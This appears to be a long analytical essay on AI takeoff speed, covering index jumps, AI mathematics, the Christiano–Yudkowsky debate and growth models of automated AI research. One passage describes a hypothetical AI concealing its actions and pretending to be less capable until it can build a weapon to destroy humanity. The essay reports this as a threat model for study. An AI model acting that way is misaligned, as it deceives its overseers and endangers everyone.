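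Fifteen of the trends also changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year. After a 140-year jump in 1987, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

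### Claude Mythos Preview and the four-month jump

The same question came up in April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The method, which comes from exam design, estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

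For some time, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen almost linearly, by about 15.7 points a year. One analyst, reading Anthropic's chart, put Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At the earlier pace, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. It took two months, so by AI Impacts' measure the jump was about four months of progress beyond the trend.

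That figure is rough. If each reading is off by one point, the true gain could be from six to ten points, and the jump from two and a half to five and a half months. The scores themselves are much less certain, because few existing tests are hard enough to measure a model this capable. Anthropic describes the error bars as "quite large". Anthropic also fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model was chosen as the turning point. At the highest ratio, Mythos Preview represents between eight and nine months of progress at the earlier rate, made in two months.

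A release date is also partly a business decision. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that if a full release had followed a month later, the same six months of progress would have taken three months. If Anthropic had waited until early August to announce the same model, it would have been on trend.

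Todd also reports an estimate that puts Mythos Preview about on trend on Epoch's public index. His best guess is that the result differs from Anthropic's because Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and more tasks for AI agents, while progress at the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. As one of his readers noticed, the estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so it is not an independent check.

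Todd suggests that the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up, since it had been behind on the public index. Anthropic might also have increased its computing power at a rate it couldn't sustain. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so it was perhaps five times as large. Todd finds these explanations more plausible than the idea that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, but it says it cannot publish the details.

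Later models provide a better test than any of these arguments. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line, and so was Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The values shift slightly when Anthropic recalculates the index, but the best score had risen by about one point since April, whereas the old pace would have added four or five. Both models were still above the old trend line, so Anthropic had kept some of its lead. But as of July, the jump had not led to a much steeper trend.

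A jump of four months is far below AI Impacts' threshold, which is ten years of progress at the previous rate. That threshold suits bridges and ships, but it could miss important jumps in AI. If AI would take only two or three years to get from AGI to superintelligence on trend, no jump along the way could reach ten years, and a jump of one year might decide which company or country got there first. The size of a jump in AI has to be compared with the time people need to respond.

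A general index can also hide a much larger change in one ability. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the Firefox web browser and asked them to build working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. A security team that had planned around Opus 4.6 would have learned little about this change from a general index that was four months ahead of schedule.

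### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of the idea of continuity because an open problem counts as solved only once somebody has the whole solution, though partial progress may still be valuable.

Some of the jumps in Grace's study arose in a similar way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding ocean liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the ocean without stopping required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft reached that range in 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners. The transatlantic record therefore jumped by about 350 years in a single day, although aircraft had improved fairly gradually over the previous sixteen years. Anyone who followed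 the range and speed of aircraft, and not just the record, could have anticipated the jump.

Something similar could happen with AI and open problems. Imagine that AI's mathematical ability rises by one point a month and that an AI solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. Human mathematicians have already solved everything up to a difficulty of 100, and 400 open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 120. An AI that starts at 80 solves no open problems for the first twenty months. It then solves twenty a month until none are left, even though its ability has risen at the same rate throughout.

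The record fits this picture fairly well. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high school competition in 2024. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 it was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. In October, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI companies have also published hundreds of other important results, including solutions to problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

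Two months before the Millennium Prize result, this was hard to see in the count of solved problems. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), the research organisation METR looked for changes of pace on five well-known lists of open problems. It found that AI had helped to solve three of the problems that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from one of the lists, by the mathematician Ben Green. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, mathematicians and AI together solved two and a half, when the old pace would have produced about one. Only one Millennium Prize problem had been solved in 26 years, so there was no trend from which to measure a jump.

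The order in which AI solved the problems is better evidence. It solved neglected problems first, then more prominent ones, such as the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations that had been on a 1998 list of problems for the next century. People could observe what the in-between systems did. If ability had jumped, AI might have gone from solving no open problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem with one new model. But a few large steps in quick succession would look much the same as continuous progress, because less than a year separated the neglected problems from the Jacobian conjecture, and nobody has a single scale of difficulty that runs from school competitions to the Millennium Prize.

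A monthly count of solutions reflects companies' budgets and publicity as well as their models' ability. Companies can use far more computing power on a problem once they think a model might solve it. They also choose when to publish, and Patel suspects they released some of these results to promote forthcoming models.

People who followed the subject closely still disagreed about what was coming. In the same summer that METR found only weak evidence, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected AI to settle at least a million conjectures and open problems by the end of the year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he moved the date to 2030 or sooner, largely because of mathematics. He was also impressed by METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress on well-scoped tasks within a year. A smooth rise in ability gives people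 little warning if they watch only the number of solved problems.

Even within mathematics, the answer depends on what one measures. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of study. By that measure, AI has hardly improved. METR found that results varied even more outside mathematics. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six security flaws in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026, or six and a half years' worth at the 2025 pace. Over the same months, the chess program Stockfish improved at about its usual rate, and the best known limit on how quickly a computer can multiply very large grids of numbers didn't change. METR suggests that people may have spent more money looking for security flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping improvements to their own algorithms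 secret.

Anyone who claims that AI progress is continuous therefore needs to say which measure and time scale they mean. The hardest mathematics that AI could do advanced through recognisable stages from year to year, but the number of important open problems it had solved went from a handful to hundreds within a few months. A mathematician who checked every week would have had a good deal of warning from the first measure, while a government that takes two years to pass a law would have experienced both as a jump.

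## Arguments over whether there will be a sudden jump

People who expect AI to jump above its trend usually have a specific reason, and most of these reasons concern the nature of intelligence rather than the history of technology. Christiano answered several of them in his 2018 essay on slow takeoff. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay section by section in an online chat, and the two then debated it. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), covers nearly every argument either side still uses. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

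### Apes and humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago, too recently for natural selection to have changed more than a limited number of genes. Yet only humans build anything like nuclear power plants. Extra brain cells alone don't seem to explain the difference. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced a species that dominates the planet. If a modest change in brain design could make that difference, a modest change in an AI system's design might also greatly increase its abilities.

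Scott Alexander calculates how sudden this would be if AI research followed the same timetable, though he calls the comparison forced. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI research, from 1955 to 2022, when he was writing, is about one year.

Christiano accepts that humans gained power abruptly but doubts that AI will. He argues that a chimpanzee's evolutionary success depends very little on doing science or passing on knowledge, so small changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. When evolution began to favour such abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers, however, want useful systems all along, so they would make the same kind of change as soon as they could, while their systems were still weak, and it would look like one improvement among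 many. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would have done so at the start.

Christiano also argued that there is a limit to how much the human case should change someone's view. If evolution had a one-in-three chance of producing such a leap even when intelligence improves smoothly with better design, then seeing the leap can at most triple the odds that intelligence improves in jumps. Someone who began at 10%, or odds of one to nine, should end no higher than three to nine, or 25%. Yudkowsky objects to the one-in-three figure. He thinks people tend to overestimate the probability of a theory when they need it to explain away the few awkward facts they have.

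His main reply is that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Selection for chipping flint and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics, with no further change to its design. So at least one small change to an ape-like mind makes it vastly more general. Developers could come across another such change, whatever they were trying to build.

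AI Impacts questions whether the change was in individual minds. Humans may owe their success mainly to language and other ways of sharing discoveries. If so, the leap was in what groups could do, and it is weaker evidence that a slightly better mind is vastly more powerful on its own.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first, which he gives a 50% chance, is that a simple change would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second, which he gives a 30% chance, is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems.

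Ngo doubts the first claim because culture may be nearly worthless to an animal that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten rounds of copying before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it lasts about twenty. Better memory or social skills could therefore make culture suddenly more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

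Against the second claim, he points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about their limits. Researchers also leave most of the detailed design of a modern AI system to the training process and understand little of the result, which makes it easier to overlook something important. If a good idea is more useful to someone with more computing power, an idea found late will produce a larger jump than it would have earlier.

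I find the second doubt more persuasive than the first, but an overlooked idea doesn't have to cause a large jump when people finally take it up. Neural networks later transformed image recognition, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years' progress in that field. Christiano's argument depends on developers continuing to test their systems for usefulness, so that they notice a good change when they make one, even if they didn't foresee it.

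### A missing ingredient

Yudkowsky thinks general reasoning may have a core that does very little until it is complete, so a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights might have much less than 95% of the ability. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none of these was a working aeroplane that flew 80% slower. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

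AI Impacts lists several reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple enough for such a discovery. For example, evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might be enough for a large class of intellectual work. But large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. To expect one here, AI Impacts would want a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and evidence that unusually simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

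Christiano replied that designers can trade one quality for another. If generality is very valuable, they will accept a system that is slow, expensive or clumsy to get some of it early. The first general AI would then be much weaker than a person. Yudkowsky thought this "very plausibly true" but denied that it would leave much time before a stronger system, because the developers might respond to an exciting result by giving the project a hundred times as much computing power.

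People can also make up for a serious gap in an AI's abilities by working alongside it. A brilliant animal with such a gap dies, because it has to find food, avoid predators and raise young by itself. Ngo mentions this human help as a reason to expect AI's economic value to rise fairly smoothly even if researchers overlook large insights, and it fits how programmers have used AI so far.

The best recent candidate for a missing ingredient is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether graphs of AI progress jump where transformers come in. Christiano thought not, although he had only one good graph in mind. He said transformers helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making the models bigger, and that they arrived before people were testing AI on the tasks where they help most. Yudkowsky answered that the dangerous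 ingredient might start the same way, with no big jump on familiar tasks but much faster improvement on a few that nobody was paying attention to. That is possible, but it also means that smooth progress on familiar tasks could not be evidence against his view.

### Criticality

Yudkowsky takes another argument from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. If every thousand neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, a reaction that starts with a thousand dies out after producing about a million in total. If they lead to 1,001, which is only 0.2% more, the reaction keeps growing, and the ten-thousandth generation has about 22 million neutrons.

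Self-improvement could have a similar threshold. If each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out; otherwise it sustains itself. Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier, or an hour.

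The same arithmetic also supports Christiano, because a reaction just below the threshold already has large effects. If each improvement leads to half of another, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two, so AI research would get twice as much out of every discovery. At nine-tenths of another improvement it would get ten times as much, and at ninety-nine hundredths a hundred times. Researchers could hardly miss this, provided they approached the threshold slowly enough for the extra improvements to arrive. Enrico Fermi's team, which built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict when it would become critical.

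Christiano expects that AI will at some point make the whole field, people and machines together, twice as productive, then double productivity again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so there is no reason to expect it to be doubling its ability every ten seconds by then. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to say when this had happened. Christiano did think a hard takeoff very likely in one case, if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research and then one day started.

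Alexander finds the nuclear comparison confusing, because an AI's improvements don't disappear the way neutrons do. He imagines an immortal Elon Musk who can edit his own brain and spends a year finding a change that adds one IQ point. The next change might take longer, because he has already used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is slightly cleverer. Musk probably becomes superintelligent eventually in both cases, so the dispute is about how long it takes. Alexander also doubts that only a fully general AI could do a large part of AI research. Interns do much of the work in some laboratories, though they still need the professor for the hardest problems. AI's present share of the work at the leading companies supports his view.

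An AI's behavior could also change suddenly while its abilities rise smoothly, if its situation crosses a threshold. An AI that could hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious, but it might act once it was confident of hiding everything. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less capable than it is, so people would see very little before the catastrophe.

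AI Impacts has a general answer to arguments that crossing a threshold will cause a sudden jump. Suppose that guns become a hundred times more useful once a bullet travels faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers will get a far better gun at a far higher price. The speed of bullets may jump, but value for money hardly does. This answer works well for things customers want, but nobody is paying developers to make AI better at deceiving its operators, so there is no market to smooth out a gain in concealment.

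### When abilities spread faster than good behaviour

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that the most dangerous jump, which he called the "sharp left turn", would be in how widely an AI's abilities apply. He expected that an AI would at some point acquire reasoning that works far outside its training, much as human reasoning turned out to work for spaceflight. He expected that its alignment, meaning how closely its goals match what its developers intended, would not carry over in the same way.

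Soares expects the difference because bad reasoning leads to failures that expose it. An engineer with false beliefs about steel builds a bridge that collapses, and an AI would get similar feedback in every field. Its goals would get no comparable correction, because an AI that wants the wrong thing can still build excellent bridges. He again cites human history as a precedent. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but once people were clever enough, they invented contraception. Methods that had kept weaker systems well behaved could fail in the same way, just when the AI became dangerous.

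This argument combines two claims, that an AI's abilities will spread suddenly and that its good behaviour will not keep up. Either could be true without the other. Good behaviour might not keep up even if abilities spread slowly, and an AI whose abilities spread suddenly might still keep the goals that its developers gave it.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues against a sudden jump. For most of evolutionary history, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, because only its genes passed to the next generation. Humans began to pass on this knowledge through culture, which let them use learning that evolution had been wasting by a factor of perhaps a billion. AI companies train each new model from scratch, but they have no comparable waste to recover, because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times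 as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing all of that work would add very little.

This is a good answer to the comparison with human culture, but it covers only the computing power that companies spend on training. AI systems also work things out while in use, and may forget most of them when the job is over. If somebody found a way for millions of copies to keep and share what they learned, progress could speed up sharply, more like what happened to humans. Such a method would obviously be profitable, so Christiano would expect companies to be selling poor versions of it years earlier.

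### Why a slightly worse system should come first

Christiano's case for continuous progress is mostly economic. Before anyone can build an AI that does something extremely well, somebody will be able to build one that does it slightly less well. That AI will be nearly as valuable, so people will want to build it, and many of them will have the money. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum for a less capable AI that could transform the world. Similarly, if an AI can reach superintelligence in a day, there should have been one years before that could do it in a month, and that earlier AI would have reached superintelligence first. AI Impacts' historical study found that large jumps were rare, which suggests that other technologies usually progress gradually too.

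Yudkowsky objects to every step of this argument. He says the slightly worse AI may exist only briefly, or only as a prototype. It may also be nearly as advanced without being nearly as valuable. As a comparison, he knows of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He is most doubtful that people will spend their money on the right thing beforehand.

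He explains this last doubt with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who thinks that innovators have to believe in "secrets", things that somebody could find out but that few people know. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano assumes that the path to AGI contains no secrets. Nobody could spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, because competitors would have seen its value and moved in. Yudkowsky says that a world that efficient would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. In the actual world, inventors often succeed with approaches close to, but outside, those that receive most of the money. When the Wright brothers flew, total spending on ways to travel was enormous, but very little of it went on aeroplanes. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, companies were investing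 billions in better software, but no other medium-sized team with similar computing power was attempting this.

Christiano draws the opposite lesson from Go. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that rapid progress was possible because people had previously invested extremely little in the game. Individual programmers had set the earlier records before a large laboratory took over. He estimated that the resulting jump was equal to a few years of progress, and argued that a new investor could not produce a similar jump in an industry that had already spent trillions.

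Heavy spending leaves fewer easy gains, but only in the research directions it funds. Christiano's argument also depends on spending growing gradually. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the industry went from spending $100 billion on research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives the most developed recent argument that investment is going into the wrong kind of AI. Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI, accepts that language models may keep improving gradually. But he expects the danger to come from another kind of AI, closer in design to the human brain, which would appear suddenly and need far less computing power.

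Byrnes believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the brain. The human genome is too small to contain a very complicated brain design, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He argues that the brain's learning method must therefore be fairly compact and extremely general. If language models don't use that method, we can infer little from their steady progress about the systems that will.

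In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like AI is good enough to impress people, only zero to thirty person-years of research remain before superintelligence. His estimate is low because he expects such an AI to look unimpressive until its builders have almost finished it. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. A thousand researchers could do thirty person-years of work in eleven days, but a million person-years would take them a thousand years.

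One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that language models also have a simple core that somebody could explain in a thirty-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get from the idea to today's systems. I think this is the best reply to the low estimate, because the length of a design's description is a poor guide to how long the design took to develop. Another reader saw no strong reason to expect a much better design within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central method.

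Language models could also find the new design themselves. But if they first had to become better than human AI researchers, they would already have changed the world a great deal, and the new AI would not arrive in the "utterly unprepared world" that Byrnes describes. So his scenario is most plausible if language models stall, or if people find the new design fairly soon.

Byrnes's scenario would become more likely if language models kept failing at the same kinds of work however large they became, for instance if they could not invent a new concept, remember it and build on it for months without going astray. It would be stronger evidence if a small team's unusual design learned a few difficult tasks with very little data and computing power, although by his own estimate this might come too late to be of much use. The scenario would become less likely if language models did sustained, original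 work in fields where nobody can quickly check the answers, or if brain-like designs appeared and each was only a little better than the last.

So far the evidence is mixed. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only recombine what people have already written. But Toby Ord observes that AI has shown little sign of finding profound new fields of study, and that ability is much closer to the one Byrnes thinks is missing.

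### What has happened since 2021

Christiano's prediction about investment has held up well. In 2021 he estimated that around $10 billion a year was being spent on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach something like trillions before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that a world with that much investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would keep AI from earning enough to justify it. Spending on data centres in the United States alone has since risen to roughly $400 billion a year above its earlier trend, a large part of the way to trillions.

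Christiano was also right about the general course of AI coding, predicting poor assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and a large effect on programmers' speed well before the end. Yudkowsky expected jumps but said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should surprise him much. However, Christiano underestimated the pace. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would start at less than $10 million a year and then double annually, which implies at most about $320 million a year by 2026, but AI coding tools now earn many times that.

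I think the most important evidence for Christiano's view is that systems of intermediate generality exist. In 2021 Yudkowsky described AI as memorising shallow patterns and not generalising far beyond its data. He wrote that there might be a stage between that and human generality, but that nobody had seen it. Today's AI agents look very much like that stage. They do a good deal of expert work in several fields, but they have obvious weaknesses and have not taken over the world. This rules out one version of the missing-ingredient argument, in which AI stays nearly useless for research until it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, though a later jump is still possible.

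Yudkowsky has the better case on competition. Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI as rivals forced down its very high prices. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had already remarked that its lead didn't look like something Christiano's view would predict. The lead shows that a company can stay well ahead for years even when the rewards for catching up are enormous, though a lead in selling chips is not a sudden jump in AI.

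The nearest thing to a formal test was a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano calculated that a gold medal should double the weight an observer gave Yudkowsky relative to Christiano, because Yudkowsky thought it twice as likely. If there was no gold medal, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only 1.1, because the two probabilities for that outcome were close, at 92% and 84%. He added that it would be reasonable to update less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

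In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Readers disagreed about whether this met the exact terms. Yudkowsky had clearly made the better forecast, though it is much less clear that he had the better theory of takeoff. The company's announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* describes steady progress through harder tests, from problems that take top humans about six seconds to ones that take a minute, ten minutes and a hundred minutes. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved by then. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed the medal. Christiano was wrong about how soon AI would reach this level, but the result doesn't show a jump.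 One of his readers suggested that people confused slow progress with smooth progress partly because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

Both sides can still claim that events support them because they expect much the same world until very late. In Alexander's summary, both Christiano and Yudkowsky believe that everything will grow at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky believes this will last only until we suddenly die. Christiano complained that someone who makes no predictions about the years before then should not claim credit when events in those years are surprising.

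Years without a jump are still some evidence against one. Suppose that someone who expects a jump thinks it could come when general-purpose AI earns anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with an equal chance for each factor of ten. Revenue has passed $10 billion, which covers three of the six factors of ten in that range, so on this person's view there was a 50% chance that the jump would have happened by now. Since it hasn't, the odds in favour of a gradual takeoff should have doubled. Someone who expects a jump can reply that their view never implied this range, because it concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and has nothing to do with what language models earn. That position is consistent, and Byrnes's argument gives a reason for holding it. But anyone who holds it can't also count the surprising successes of language models as evidence for a jump.

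Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on how to interpret one possible observation. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if this happened, and AI was clearly the cause, it would fit Christiano's view of the future much better than his own. Annual growth has so far been far below 10%.

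## How AI research done by AI could make steady progress rapid

In Christiano's forecast for AI research, productivity doubles again after six months and then after three, without any jumps. If the wait kept halving, every later doubling would arrive within a year of the first. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a company whose AI could fully replace its staff might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year if it put that AI to work on AI research.

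The acceleration would come from a loop in which AI systems do research that leads to better AI systems, and the better systems do more research on the same chips. The company's research workforce therefore grows without any hiring. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on improvements to software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, because a company can put a better model to work on its research almost immediately, without waiting for better chips. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

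AI companies already use AI to do part of their research and development. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. People still do the rest or supervise it closely.

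### A model of the loop

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how researchers produce ideas, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how later writers adapted it to AI:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI, or how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. Ȧ is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

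The other two symbols stand for things that hold research back. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much a team loses by working in parallel. Researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so twice as many researchers usually get less than twice as much done. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce increases its output by only 52%. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes the percentage gain from the same amount of research about 24% smaller.

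With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model keeps slowing down. But once AI does all the research, the workforce depends on how good the AI is. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then L = C · A, and the model becomes:

Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

A now appears twice, because more efficient AI means both a larger workforce and harder remaining problems. Growth speeds up when λ is greater than β, even if the number of chips stays the same.

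Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The workforce is then twice as large and does 1.52 times as much research, but each unit of research yields a percentage gain only 0.76 times as large. Progress is therefore about 15% faster, so the next doubling takes 13% less time, or about 5.2 months. The one after that takes about 4.5 months. Because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, the total never exceeds about 46 months, however many doublings there are. If the values of λ and β are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

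| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| Time for endless doublings | 46 months | No limit | No limit |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. That takes just under three years in the first column and ten years in the last, although the first doubling takes the same time in both. Even a small gap between λ and β makes a large difference once it has compounded.

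Researchers usually summarise the balance in one number, the returns to research effort, r. In this model r is λ divided by β, so it is 1.5 in the first column and about 0.67 in the last. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the first column and 0.8 in the last. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both have their dividing line at 1, but an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other. Here r always means λ divided by β.

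In the model, r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take only 7% less time than the last. The total time would be about 90 months instead of 46.

The model also leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. A measures how cheaply a company can run AI that does research about as well as a person, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more effective.

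### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made an early and influential argument that they do. In 2014 he proposed that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. If the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design an AI only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team in the same time. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it, so repeating the process would not produce more intelligent AIs.

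This assumes that the AI has to start from nothing, but it would more likely improve on its own design. Suppose that reaching level 2 takes four units of work in total, reaching level 4 takes sixteen, and an AI does as many units of work a month as its level. The AI then gains half a level every month, so progress continues without exploding. It gets from level 1 to 2 in two months, from 2 to 4 in four, and from 4 to 8 in eight. In the growth model, Naam's square law is the case where λ is 1, β is 2 and r is one half.

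Naam also pointed out that loops of this kind already exist. Intel gave tens of thousands of clever people excellent computers, which they used to design better computers, and progress was fast but fairly steady. Chan and colleagues accept that better chips help people design chips, but they argue that AI may be different because of how much of the work it does. Chips ran the design software while people did most of the thinking, so doubling a chip's speed did little to speed up the next design. If AI does almost all the research, doubling its output comes close to doubling the whole effort.

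That answers the comparison with Intel but not the square law, which is a claim about how quickly difficulty rises. Past research gives some evidence about this. If research labour and efficiency have both been growing at steady rates, the growth model implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if research labour doubled every year and efficiency doubled every eight months, efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of labour, so r was 1.5.

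Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used empirical evidence of this sort to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate from Ho and Whitfill, who analyzed historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

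An r of 1.2 to 1.9 is well above Naam's one half, but the estimate is uncertain. The data are limited, and the model treats very different kinds of research as one quantity. The easiest discoveries may also run out, which would lower r during the explosion. And the human researchers in the historical data kept getting more chips, so some of the progress credited to their labour may have come from the chips.

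### Chips, experiments and waiting

The AI researcher Ege Erdil bases his main objection on this last point. He expects full automation to take much longer than most people at the leading companies do. Researchers get most of their knowledge about AI from experiments, and large experiments use many chips. Over the past decade, research teams and their computing power grew together, so it's hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, Erdil expects most of them would spend their time waiting for results.

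We can't answer this with the growth model, because it includes no experiments and uses C only to run the researchers. A common extension multiplies two inputs, labour and research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a version by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. On the same chips, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 12.6 times as fast. More labour always helps in this model, though by less and less. Erdil worries that the two inputs are more like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless once the wheels run out.

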